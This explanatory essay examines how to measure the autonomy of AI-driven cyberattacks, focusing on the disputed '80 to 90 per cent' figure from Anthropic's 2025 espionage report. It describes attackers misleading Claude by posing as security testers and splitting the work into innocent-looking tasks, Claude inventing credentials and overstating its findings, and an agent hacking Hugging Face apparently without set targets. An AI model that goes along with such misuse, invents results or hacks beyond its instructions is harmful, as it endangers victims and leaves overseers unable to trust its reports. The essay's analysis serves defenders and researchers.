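# How to measure how autonomous an AI-driven operation actually was

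## What does it mean to say that an AI carried out an operation?

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an AI model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers. A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that hackers had used AI tools to find and exploit software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (quoted in Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026).

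Both claims are about autonomy, the extent to which a system chooses and carries out steps without human direction. Both concern an operation, a series of actions towards one goal, from choosing the target to using the result. Anthropic's claim gives an AI share, which is the part of an operation credited to AI as a fraction of a stated total, the denominator. Eighty per cent of the commands, 80 per cent of the hours and 80 per cent of the decisions are three different findings, and a reader must know the denominator to tell them apart. Google's claim has no number, but it amounts to 100 per cent of some total.

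Most documented cases are cyberattacks, but engineers working on cars, cockpits and weapons faced the problem of measuring autonomy first.

### Models, agents and logs

A model, in this setting, is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot act on another computer by itself. It can write a command, but the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, has to run it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run. The tool might search the web, open a file or send a command to a distant machine. The harness passes the result back to the model, which then produces another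 call. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools in a loop like this, choosing each step based on the last result.

Lassiter and Bent found no standard definition of "agent". They compare OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with a definition from Anthropic that requires the model to direct its own processes and tool use. Both definitions include independence, so calling a system an agent would settle part of the question of how independent it was before anyone had looked at the evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which leaves open how closely a person steers it.

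A log is a record of events, usually timestamped. The harness can log everything the model wrote and every tool it called. The company that runs the model may keep another log, and the computers the operation acts on keep telemetry, which is a record of what happened on them. These records may not agree. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

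An action is one recorded step, such as a command or a tool call, and the analyst chooses how much counts as one step. Suppose an agent makes one tool call that launches a program, and the program sends a million requests to a website. The harness log shows one action, while the website's telemetry shows a million. Anyone who reports a share of actions therefore has to state what they counted as one action.

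### The stages of an intrusion

Someone first chooses a target, such as a particular ministry or any firm that runs a certain out-of-date program. Reconnaissance means finding out which machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works there. Entry means getting onto one machine, through a flaw in its software, with a stolen password, or because an employee opened a malicious attachment. That machine is seldom the one that matters, so the intruder moves through the network, collecting more passwords and trying them on other systems. Theft means copying data out of the network. Finally, someone uses the data, by reading it for intelligence, selling it, or demanding money to keep it private.

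The stages of an operation differ greatly in how many commands they take and how much each command matters. Reconnaissance can take thousands of commands, and the attacker loses little by getting most of them wrong. Choosing the target may take one typed line, but that line determines who gets hurt. A count of commands therefore gives almost no weight to the choice of victim, which people made in the 2025 campaign. The meaning of a claim also depends on which stages it covers. "The intrusion" often means the stretch from reconnaissance to theft, and an AI could handle all of that while people handled everything before and after it.

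### Automation without choice

Automation is a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do, even if the machine only follows a fixed script. For example, a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks websites for known weaknesses, can send a million requests overnight unattended. It makes no choices, because its author decided in advance which weaknesses it checks for.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) draws on robotics to argue that security companies habitually sell automated products as autonomous ones. He contrasts older scanners, which crawl a site and flag whatever matches a known signature, with agents, which can pick the parts of the site that look promising, write an attack for them, run it and interpret the result. He also requires an autonomous system to make its choices from understanding and not just from pattern matching, but no log can show understanding.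 For measurement, a weaker test is enough, which is whether the system chose its next step based on the last result without anyone having specified that choice beforehand.

By contrast, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It treats the range of things the agent can intentionally do as a separate property, agency. For example, it classes an agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision as low in agency and high in autonomy. Under the definition of autonomy given at the start, a system must make choices as well as operate without direction. A scanner on a timer meets only the second requirement, though it would score highly on a test that measured only the absence of a person.

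The difference affects the measured AI share because a harness usually contains a good deal of ordinary script. A step may come from a person, the model, or code that someone wrote earlier. An investigator who sorts every step into "human" or "AI" will probably count the scripted steps as AI, which raises the AI share even though the model made no additional choices.

### Four questions in one percentage

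Even a carefully counted percentage can combine the answers to four different questions: who did the work, who made the decisions, who supervised, and who started the operation and set its goal.

Work is the easiest to count because it leaves the most records. Counting decisions takes more judgement. A decision point is a moment when a choice changes the course or consequences of the operation, and most actions are not decision points. For example, the four-hundredth command in a search through a file server mostly follows from the first.

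In ordinary programming, an AI can take most of the steps while a person makes most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average. If each prompt and each action counts as one step, Claude took roughly 40 of the 44 steps, or 91 per cent. The attributions are a model's reading of transcripts, and these users were writing software, so the exact figures should not be applied to intrusions. But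 a person can clearly be in charge while an AI takes around nine-tenths of the steps.

A *human input* is any instruction, approval, correction or manual step by a person during the operation, and an *unattended run* is a stretch of agent activity between two human inputs. A person is *in the loop* if the agent has to stop at some step and wait for them. A person is *on the loop* if the agent carries on while they watch and can interrupt. People are *out of the loop* if nobody is in a position to change what happens in time. Someone who watches but never interrupts leaves no input in the log, so a long unattended run could mean that people were on the loop or out of it.

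Users move between these positions as they gain experience. In Claude Code data that Anthropic published in February 2026, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, which is a move from being in the loop to being on it. Counting only approvals would have made this look like a loss of supervision.

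XBOW, a company that sells an AI system for finding security flaws, called its product "fully autonomous" after it topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this review disqualifies the claim, because anyone with a veto is a working part of the system, even if they review its output hours later. The disagreement is largely about where the operation ends. The objection seems right if the operation includes submitting the reports, but too strict if the claim covers only the search for flaws.

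The fourth question, about the start and the goal, is the one that "without a human in the loop" does not address. Google attributed the activity behind its claim to Russian-speaking hackers, so by its own account people were behind the tool.

An invented case shows how the four answers can differ. At nine in the evening a criminal types in the name of a company and leaves the agent to work. The agent runs 600 reconnaissance commands. At eleven the harness pauses it for approval, which the criminal has required before any break-in. The criminal spends five minutes reviewing the two ways in that the agent has proposed, picks the second and goes to bed. Overnight the agent runs another 1,400 commands, moves through the network and copies the files it has rated most valuable. At seven the criminal looks through the files and decides which to sell.

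The agent carried out 2,000 of the 2,003 actions, or 99.85 per cent. Suppose an analyst lists eight decisions: which company to attack, which of its systems to examine, which ways in to propose, which one to use, which passwords to try, which machines to move to, which files to copy and which to sell. The agent made five of them. The criminal supervised the agent once, for five minutes, and left it unattended for nearly all of the other ten hours, including one run of almost eight. The criminal alone started the operation and set its goal. An analyst could honestly describe this attack as more than 99 per cent AI, or as one in which a person chose the victim, the way in and the files to sell.

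### Capability, design and use

This section is about autonomy in use, which is what the system did without a person in a particular operation. Autonomy by design is what a system is built or permitted to do without a person. Capability is what it could do if allowed. People often confuse the three, usually by treating what a system could do as what it did.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare a capable agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask before doing it. Working at ExxonMobil, they assign each system one rating for what it can do and another for what it may do, and describe a data engineering agent that they rated high on the first and deliberately held lower on the second. Feng and colleagues make a similar separation and point out that it also runs in the other direction: a weak agent can work quite alone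 if the task is simple and well defined. (Both papers use numbered levels. A level of automation is a rank on an ordered scale dividing work or authority between person and machine.)

People may also use a system differently from how it was designed. Someone may turn off every approval but watch and correct the work, or keep approvals on and click through them without reading. Anthropic's researchers therefore treat autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. They also compare capability with use. METR, an evaluation group, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In actual Claude Code use, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable,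 since METR's refers to how long a person would need and the others to how long the agent ran. Even so, the turn lengths could not have been worked out from METR's estimate.

In an attack, the company that trained the model and the attacker each design part of the system. The company may forbid hacking, while the attacker builds a harness that lets the model act without human approval. An incident report that calls the system "autonomous by design" therefore has to specify whether it means the company's design or the attacker's.

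### Who relies on the answer

Defenders care mostly about supervision. An attack that waits for human approval is slowed by the people who give it, because they sleep and can attend to only so many victims at once. Without those approvals, the attacker can go after more targets, faster, with the same staff.

Investigators who assign responsibility need to know who made the decisions and who set the goal. Zheng and colleagues argue that as people withdraw from individual steps, failures come more from how somebody specified the task than from mistakes in execution, and that at the highest level of autonomy, accountability rests with the organisation that delegated its authority. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody seems to have asked for the attack. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the development platform Hugging Face, and Otto notes that it did not appear to be aiming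 at specific targets. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer. In such a case the AI's share of the commands is close to irrelevant, and responsibility depends almost entirely on who set the agent going, with what instructions and what limits.

People who track AI risk treat autonomy as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues observe that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a threshold for greater risk. They also object that an agent that can earn money alone is hardly more dangerous than one that needs a single click of approval. People who track risk also want to know whether autonomy is increasing. It may be, but comparing "80 to 90 per cent" in 2025 with "without a human in the loop" in 2026 can't establish this, because the first is a share of work and the second describes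 supervision.

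## What did the claim of 80 to 90 per cent rest on?

Anthropic published the figure on 13 November 2025, in a 13-page report on attackers it called GTG-1002 and in a shorter post on its website. In one sentence of the report, it named the kinds of data its analysts had used, but it never published a counting method. It also published a fairly detailed account of who did what at each stage, which is more informative about the attack's autonomy than the percentage.

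### Who did what

The attackers built a harness around Claude Code and connected it to freely available hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to software. The harness broke each attack into small tasks and passed them to several instances of Claude, so that no single task looked like part of an attack. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic divides the attack into six phases.

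In the first phase, people chose and entered a target, and Claude did very little. In the second, Claude carried out reconnaissance on several targets at once with hardly any guidance. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the whole internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases. In the third phase, Claude looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and reported its findings. It then stopped until an operator approved the break-in.

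In the fourth phase, once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and worked out which systems each one opened, and operators reviewed what it had collected. Anthropic's account is inconsistent about what the operators had to authorise. In one passage they approve the use of stolen passwords to move through the network, but in another they approve only access to "particularly sensitive systems". In the fifth phase, Claude queried databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value, and people made the final decision about what to take. The sixth phase is documentation, which Claude wrote throughout. Anthropic also found evidence that the attackers later handed their access to other teams, but does not describe what those teams did.

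Anthropic gives times for two worked examples. For one break-in, it lists one to four hours of activity by Claude and two to ten minutes by the operator, who read the findings and approved the attack. For one database theft, it lists two to six hours for Claude and five to twenty minutes for the operator.

Those minutes are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic writes that the attackers therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully. Checking four hours of unreliable output properly would surely take more than ten minutes. Either the operators skipped much of the checking, or they did it at a point the timings leave out.

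The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and breached a handful. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number breached at four.

Anthropic wrote in its website post that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", a number missing from the full report. It is unclear what counts as one campaign. Anthropic uses the word for the whole affair, but it also writes in the full report that operators "began campaigns by inputting a target", which would make every target a separate campaign. On that reading, 30 targets would have needed 120 to 180 human decisions if every attack had run to the end, but most failed, so the real number would be lower. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, leaves out "per campaign" and gives four to six decision points for an operation against about thirty targets,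 so a reader would conclude that people made at most six important decisions in the entire operation.

### What the percentage was a percentage of

Anthropic described the total in four ways in November 2025. Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, added two more when he testified to Congress on 17 December. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) includes the transcript of his testimony.

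| Where | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report, summary | AI 80–90% | "tactical operations" |
| Anthropic, full report, main text | AI about 80–90% | "all tactical work" |
| Anthropic, full report, next paragraph | People 10–20% | "total effort" |
| Anthropic, website post | AI 80–90% | "the campaign" |
| Graham's spoken testimony, House Committee on Homeland Security | AI about 80–90% | "the work that previously required humans to do" |
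| Graham's written testimony, House Committee on Homeland Security | AI about 80–90%, people 10–20% | "campaign tasks" |

Tactical work is the hands-on part of an attack, and Anthropic contrasts it with the "strategic supervisory roles" that people played. If Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, people should have done the rest, but Anthropic describes almost no hands-on work by people. If the figure is a share of all effort, the remainder can be supervision, but then Claude's share of the tactical work should be close to 100 per cent. Graham's written testimony fits the second reading, because he described the remaining 10 to 20 per cent as tasks in which operators directed Claude and reviewed its output.

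If "total effort" means time, as it seems to, the timed examples do not give 80 to 90 per cent. Claude's share of the time was 95 to 97 per cent if short runs went with short reviews and long runs with long ones. It falls to about 86 per cent only if the shortest run is paired with the longest review. The examples leave out the hours people spent choosing targets and building the harness, so the share for the whole campaign could well be lower. Anthropic has not published those hours.

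In his spoken version, Graham compared the campaign with a hypothetical one carried out entirely by people. In writing, he gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. If the operator did one person's work, Claude's share was ten elevenths, or 91 per cent, so an estimate of saved labour alone could have produced a figure near the top of the range. Graham did not say that the figure came from this estimate, and he wrote that the company had "observed" the share of tasks.

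No member of the committee asked him how anyone had worked out the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Josh Brecheen, one of the two chairmen, told the hearing that attackers could now run complex campaigns with "little to no human interaction". Three weeks earlier, the majority's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), had called the same operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

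Other writers again changed what the 80 to 90 per cent was a share of. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) made it a share of "the intrusion lifecycle", from reconnaissance to data staging (gathering stolen data in one place before removing it). heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* and Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) made it a share of the intrusion activities. A note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, made it a share of "the operation". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, gives it as a share of effort, although it also concludes that people and AI working together remain the dominant pattern in cyber operations. PC Gamer, unusually, noted in *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* that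 Anthropic's own two documents disagreed, but could not tell whether the difference was intended.

The number itself hardly changed, though some writers lost its lower end. Underhill wrote "up to 90%", and VentureBeat wrote simply that the hackers had automated 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. (VentureBeat also put "10-15 skilled operators" and "months of preparation" in quotation marks as Anthropic's description of traditional campaigns. Neither phrase is in Anthropic's report.)

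People chose every target, and other teams seem to have taken over after the intrusions, so Anthropic's account supports a high AI share only for the work in between. SecureWorld's wording is closer to this than the law firm's or that on Anthropic's own website.

### The data behind the number

The full report has one sentence about method, which cites "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". At its peak the activity included thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic treats this as proof that the attackers were using an autonomous model and not an interactive assistant. The speed rules out a person typing every step, but an operator can type one instruction, let the agent run for an hour and then type another. The request rate within each run would look the same whether the campaign contained fifty such instructions or five thousand. An ordinary vulnerability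 scanner also sends many requests per second. Tempo is good evidence that a machine carried out long stretches of the work, but nobody could use it to tell whether the machine's share was 60, 80 or 99 per cent.

Anthropic also noted that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and inferred that Claude was itself analysing the stolen information, not explaining it to a human reader. This evidence supports the claim that Claude decided which data were valuable, a more consequential choice than most, but it covers only one phase of the operation.

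Anthropic corrected its website post the day after publication. It changed the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second, but left the figure of 80 to 90 per cent unchanged. The full report gives the lower rate, so this was probably a slip in the summary and not an error in the analysis.

Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. If they planned the campaign in a meeting, wrote the harness in another program or read stolen files on their own machines, Anthropic would have no record of it, and any total that includes such work is partly a guess. According to Anthropic, the harness's "orchestration logic" tracked each attack, managed the move from one phase to the next and combined results across sessions. Some or all of that may have been ordinary script, and Anthropic does not say whether it credited those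 steps to the AI.

Anthropic's analysts had read the logs, so their estimate deserves some weight. They may have based it on a count, but another team with the same logs could not repeat the calculation without knowing what the analysts counted.

### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Security researchers objected within a day, but much of their criticism had little to do with autonomy. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms,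 research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Public indicators would have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks happened, and perhaps who was behind them. They would have revealed very little about how much of the work AI did, because a network address looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

Beaumont also said the attackers had invented nothing new. PC Gamer reported a similar view from Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise, that the tools sped things up for a small fraction of attackers without changing the rules. Graham conceded to Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. This lack of novelty doesn't count against the claim of 80 to 90 per cent, because an AI could do nearly all the work in an attack that used only known techniques.

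Attribution also seems at first to be a separate question. The Record noted that Anthropic had not explained why it linked the group to Beijing. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built their own, and suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted to be seen. Klein's evidence for the link included infrastructure, the choice of targets and working hours. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group also took lunch breaks.

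The working hours are also evidence about autonomy, although Anthropic used them only for attribution. If Claude had usually worked for long periods with nobody there, its activity should have continued through lunch and into the night. The schedule suggests instead that people were at their desks for most of the campaign and that the work largely stopped when they left. Runs of one to six hours are consistent with this, since they fit inside a working day. The schedule doesn't show how closely people were watching, but it makes it seem less likely that somebody started the attack and left it to run.

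BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes a post by Daniel Card, a security researcher, who called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic sells the product it was describing, and in the same documents it advised security teams to use AI for defence. It said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences. A commercial motive is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Anthropic also reported the invented findings and the low success rate, neither of which helps to sell the product.

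Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results that nobody else could. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time, while other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. His question treats the figure as a success rate, or perhaps a compliance rate, but Anthropic's figure is the share of the work done by the AI, which could be just as high in an attack that failed. Anthropic says the attackers got the AI to comply by lying about who they were and splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. Its account of passwords the AI made up suggests that the attackers got plenty of nonsense too.

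Ars Technica asked what good it did to remove people from the process if so few attacks succeeded. That is a fair question about the method's value, but a low success rate doesn't reduce the AI's share of the work and may have raised it. An attack that fails early consists mostly of reconnaissance, which Claude did almost alone, and ends before the later points that required human approval. If Anthropic calculated the percentage across all 30 or so targets, the many failures would have pushed it up.

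Tentler's request to see logs is much more relevant to the figure. Session logs, even with the victims' names removed, would let someone else count the human inputs and see what each one did. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer, and Anthropic has not released the logs since. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but listed what was still unknown, including how often people had to intervene and which tasks the AI had accelerated compared with standard tools. Anthropic's four to six decision points partly answer the first question. The company has not answered the second, which matters because a conventional scanner might have done some of the work credited to Claude just as well.

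The other criticism that bears directly on autonomy concerns the human work needed to build and run the system, and CyberScoop got most of it from Klein himself. He called building the harness "the hardest part of this entire system" and "human intensive". Once it was built, an operator would enter a target and click a button. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work. For instance, after Claude listed a target's systems, someone had to review the list before Claude went on to the next step.

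Whether to count the building of the harness depends on what the percentage is for. A defender facing the finished harness cares about how much human attention each new attack needs, and for that purpose the building is already done. Someone asking how much of the operation was human work should include it, which would lower the AI share by an amount that nobody outside the group can calculate. Klein's summary was more modest than Anthropic's full report, which had described the attack as "largely executed without human intervention at scale". He said the work would have taken about ten people but still needed a human operator, which was "why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic".

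Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that 90 per cent was hard to accept because chaining complex phases together without human validation is difficult. She called the attack a hybrid, with the AI orchestrating under human direction. Anthropic also described people validating the work between phases, so her account is close to its own, but they differ over whether such an attack should count as autonomous. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought critics of the basic techniques were missing the point, because the new element was the AI largely running the orchestration itself. He and Mitrokotsa could both be right if Claude chose most of the steps within each phase and people decided whether the next phase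 would begin.

### Later disclosures

Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security a month later supported the critics on one point. He wrote that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at various decision points, and that operators had to spend more time checking because Claude made things up. He repeated the percentage without explaining it.

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has since added an entry for the campaign. The entry contains no percentage, and it isn't independent confirmation because it cites the same source for every technique and follows Anthropic's account closely.

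Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) returned to the campaign. It reported that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This makes the division of labour in the 2025 report more believable, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic. This time the company also included indicators of compromise, for newer cases. It called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", whereas its website post had expressed "high confidence". That change affects only the attribution and may mean little, since the new report applies "suspected" to most of its state groups.

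Anthropic did not revise or explain the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Its new report describes the effect of AI mainly in terms of an attack's speed, scale and depth, but still makes loose claims about how much of the work AI did. In one case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work", but does not specify whether this means the work done in those 34 hours or in the whole breach.

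## How can the share done by AI be calculated?

Written as a formula, the AI share of an operation is:

AI share = units credited to the AI ÷ total units in the operation

The hard part of calculating the AI's share is choosing what unit to count and deciding whether to credit each one to the AI or a human. Tian and Narayanan (2026) faced the same problem in *From Formulation to Articulation*, which looks at mathematics people produced with AI help. They argue that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless whoever reports it specifies what it measures, because time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and importance to the result can give very different answers.

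An invented attack shows how much the calculated shares can differ. A criminal picks a company, uses an agent to break into its network and copy its files, and then demands money. The log records 2,000 actions: 1,500 requests from an ordinary vulnerability scanner that the agent started, 460 other tool calls by the agent, and 40 commands that the criminal typed. The criminal worked for six hours and the agent for ten. An analyst lists 12 decision points and credits seven to the agent. Skilled people without AI would have needed 80 hours for the same attack.

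| Unit | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, crediting the scanner to the AI | (1,500 + 460) ÷ 2,000 | 98% |
| Actions, leaving the scanner out | 460 ÷ 500 | 92% |
| Actions, with the scanner as its own category | 460 ÷ 2,000 | 23% |
| Working time | 10 ÷ (10 + 6) | 62.5% |
| Stages in which the agent did most of the work | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Decision points | 7 ÷ 12 | 58% |
| Human labour replaced | (80 − 6) ÷ 80 | 92.5% |
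| Contribution to success | 0.25 ÷ 0.8 | 31% |

All eight calculations are correct, and an incident report could present any of them as the part of the attack that AI carried out.

### Actions

Counting actions measures the volume of hands-on activity and requires a complete log that shows where each entry came from. But even a good log can mislead an analyst about who originated an action. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), a proposal for jointly recording human and AI work on mathematical problems, warns that a file path or timestamp establishes provenance but not authorship. If the criminal writes a command and tells the agent to run it, the log will probably list the command as the agent's.

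The largest disagreement in the table is about the scanner. Crediting whoever starts a tool with everything it does is a bad rule, because one command can change the result by 75 points. Under this rule the AI share is 98 per cent, but it would be about 23 per cent if the criminal, rather than the AI, had started the same scan and the rest of the attack had been identical.

Leaving the scanner out puts the agent's share at 92 per cent, which fairly describes how the person and the agent divided the steps that one of them chose. Counting the scanner separately gives 75 per cent for the scanner, 23 for the agent and 2 for the person. This version is the most useful because readers can work out the other two results from it. However, quoting only the 23 per cent would suggest that people did the other 77.

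Scripted code inside the harness raises the same issue. XBOW's system, for example, checks its results with what the company calls validators. One kind opens a web page in an automated browser to see whether an attack works there, and in some cases a second language model checks the findings of the first. Mayoral-Vilches classes all of these as scripted tests, not strategic reasoning. That seems right for the browser but less clearly right for the second model, which has to judge a case that nobody wrote a rule for. An analyst could reasonably credit that step to the AI.

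The count also depends on how finely the harness divides the work. An agent can put 20 commands into one file and run them all with a single tool call. If this agent had always done that, its 460 calls would shrink to 23 and its share without the scanner would fall from 92 per cent to 37, even though the victim's computers would have received the same commands. Grouping related actions also lowers the count in real records. The Hugging Face attack of 2026, for example, can be counted as 17,600 actions or 6,280 clusters. Both ways of counting are valid, but the analyst should choose the rule before counting and apply it to the person's commands as well.

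The other hard choice is whether to count failed work. Suppose that only 60 of the agent's 460 calls, and 30 of the criminal's 40 commands, helped lead to the stolen files. Counting only those steps gives an AI share of 67 per cent. Counting everything gives a clumsy agent a higher share, because an agent that tries 200 passwords that don't work adds 200 actions to its total. Some measures of agent skill subtract points for failure. The Tool Dexterity Index, which Lassiter and Bent include in their survey, gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the sum by the number of opportunities. Subtracting points makes sense for measuring skill but not autonomy, since an agent that fails without human direction is still acting without it. The analyst should therefore include failed steps in the count but also report their number separately.

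### Working time

The share by time is the agent's hours divided by the total hours worked by the agent and humans. The agent's hours come from timestamps. Human hours are harder to establish, because reading, thinking and talking to accomplices leave no trace in the log. The measure captures how much human attention an attack took relative to the agent's running time.

Unfortunately, the share falls as the agent gets faster. If a newer model did the same work in five hours, its share would drop from 62.5 per cent to 45. If the harness instead ran five copies of the agent in parallel for ten hours, an analyst could count 50 agent hours and get 89 per cent. The share also depends on whether the agent's waiting time is counted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI developers delegate their own research to agents, cites a statement by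 Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. If that were true of the invented attack, the agent would have worked for only two of the ten hours, and its share would be 25 per cent.

Developers already publish such ratios. As of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday, which is an AI share of 85 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues call such proportions "bloated". Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous problem about how fluids move, for which the company ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. With a total that size, the AI share rounds to 100 per cent whether people contributed an hour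 or a month. These complications don't affect the count of human hours, such as the six that the criminal worked, so that count is often more useful on its own than the ratio.

### Stages

An analyst can also divide the operation into stages and ask in how many of them the agent's part reached some threshold. The invented attack might break down like this, leaving out the scanner:

| Stage | Agent's actions | Criminal's actions | Agent's share |
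|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Reconnaissance | 120 | 5 | 96% |
| Entry | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Moving through the network | 150 | 5 | 97% |
| Theft | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Using the data | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The agent did more than half of the work in four of the six stages, or 67 per cent. With a threshold of 95 per cent, only three stages qualify, and the share falls to 50 per cent. If a stage counts only when nobody typed anything, the share is zero. If the analyst counts only the stages from reconnaissance to theft, it is 100 per cent. Averaging the six percentages in the last column gives 63 per cent, while counting all the actions together gives 92 per cent. The average is lower because it gives the choice of victim as much weight as the whole of reconnaissance.

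The threshold matters just as much in real figures. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* splits the work of an AI developer into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5, partly so that researchers can follow the automated fraction over time. Anthropic has used the same scale to describe its own research at a single point in time. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI "leads" 26 per cent of that work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve. The share rises to over 90 per cent if the threshold is lowered by one level, to include work where AI does large pieces under close human direction, and falls to zero if the threshold is full autonomy.

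Pistillo and colleagues also object that one overall share can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, because on average people are still slightly involved in most of the work. An overall share reported for 30 attacks could likewise hide a single attack with no human input. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the building of an open AI model, contributors rated AI as highly autonomous in running experiments and deployment but far less so in designing the model's architecture. The paper recommends rating each task rather than the whole workflow.

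Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, tried reporting by stage on a larger scale. It accepted only papers with an AI as the main author, and required the human co-authors to place AI's share of the work in each of four stages into one of four bands, with cut-offs at 50 and 95 per cent. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) found that 23.3 per cent of 253 complete submissions reported at least 95 per cent AI in every stage, but only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers did. AI's share also varied between stages, which a single percentage per paper would have hidden. According to an expert comment published by Scimex, less than a third of submissions were in the top band for developing hypotheses, compared with over half for writing.

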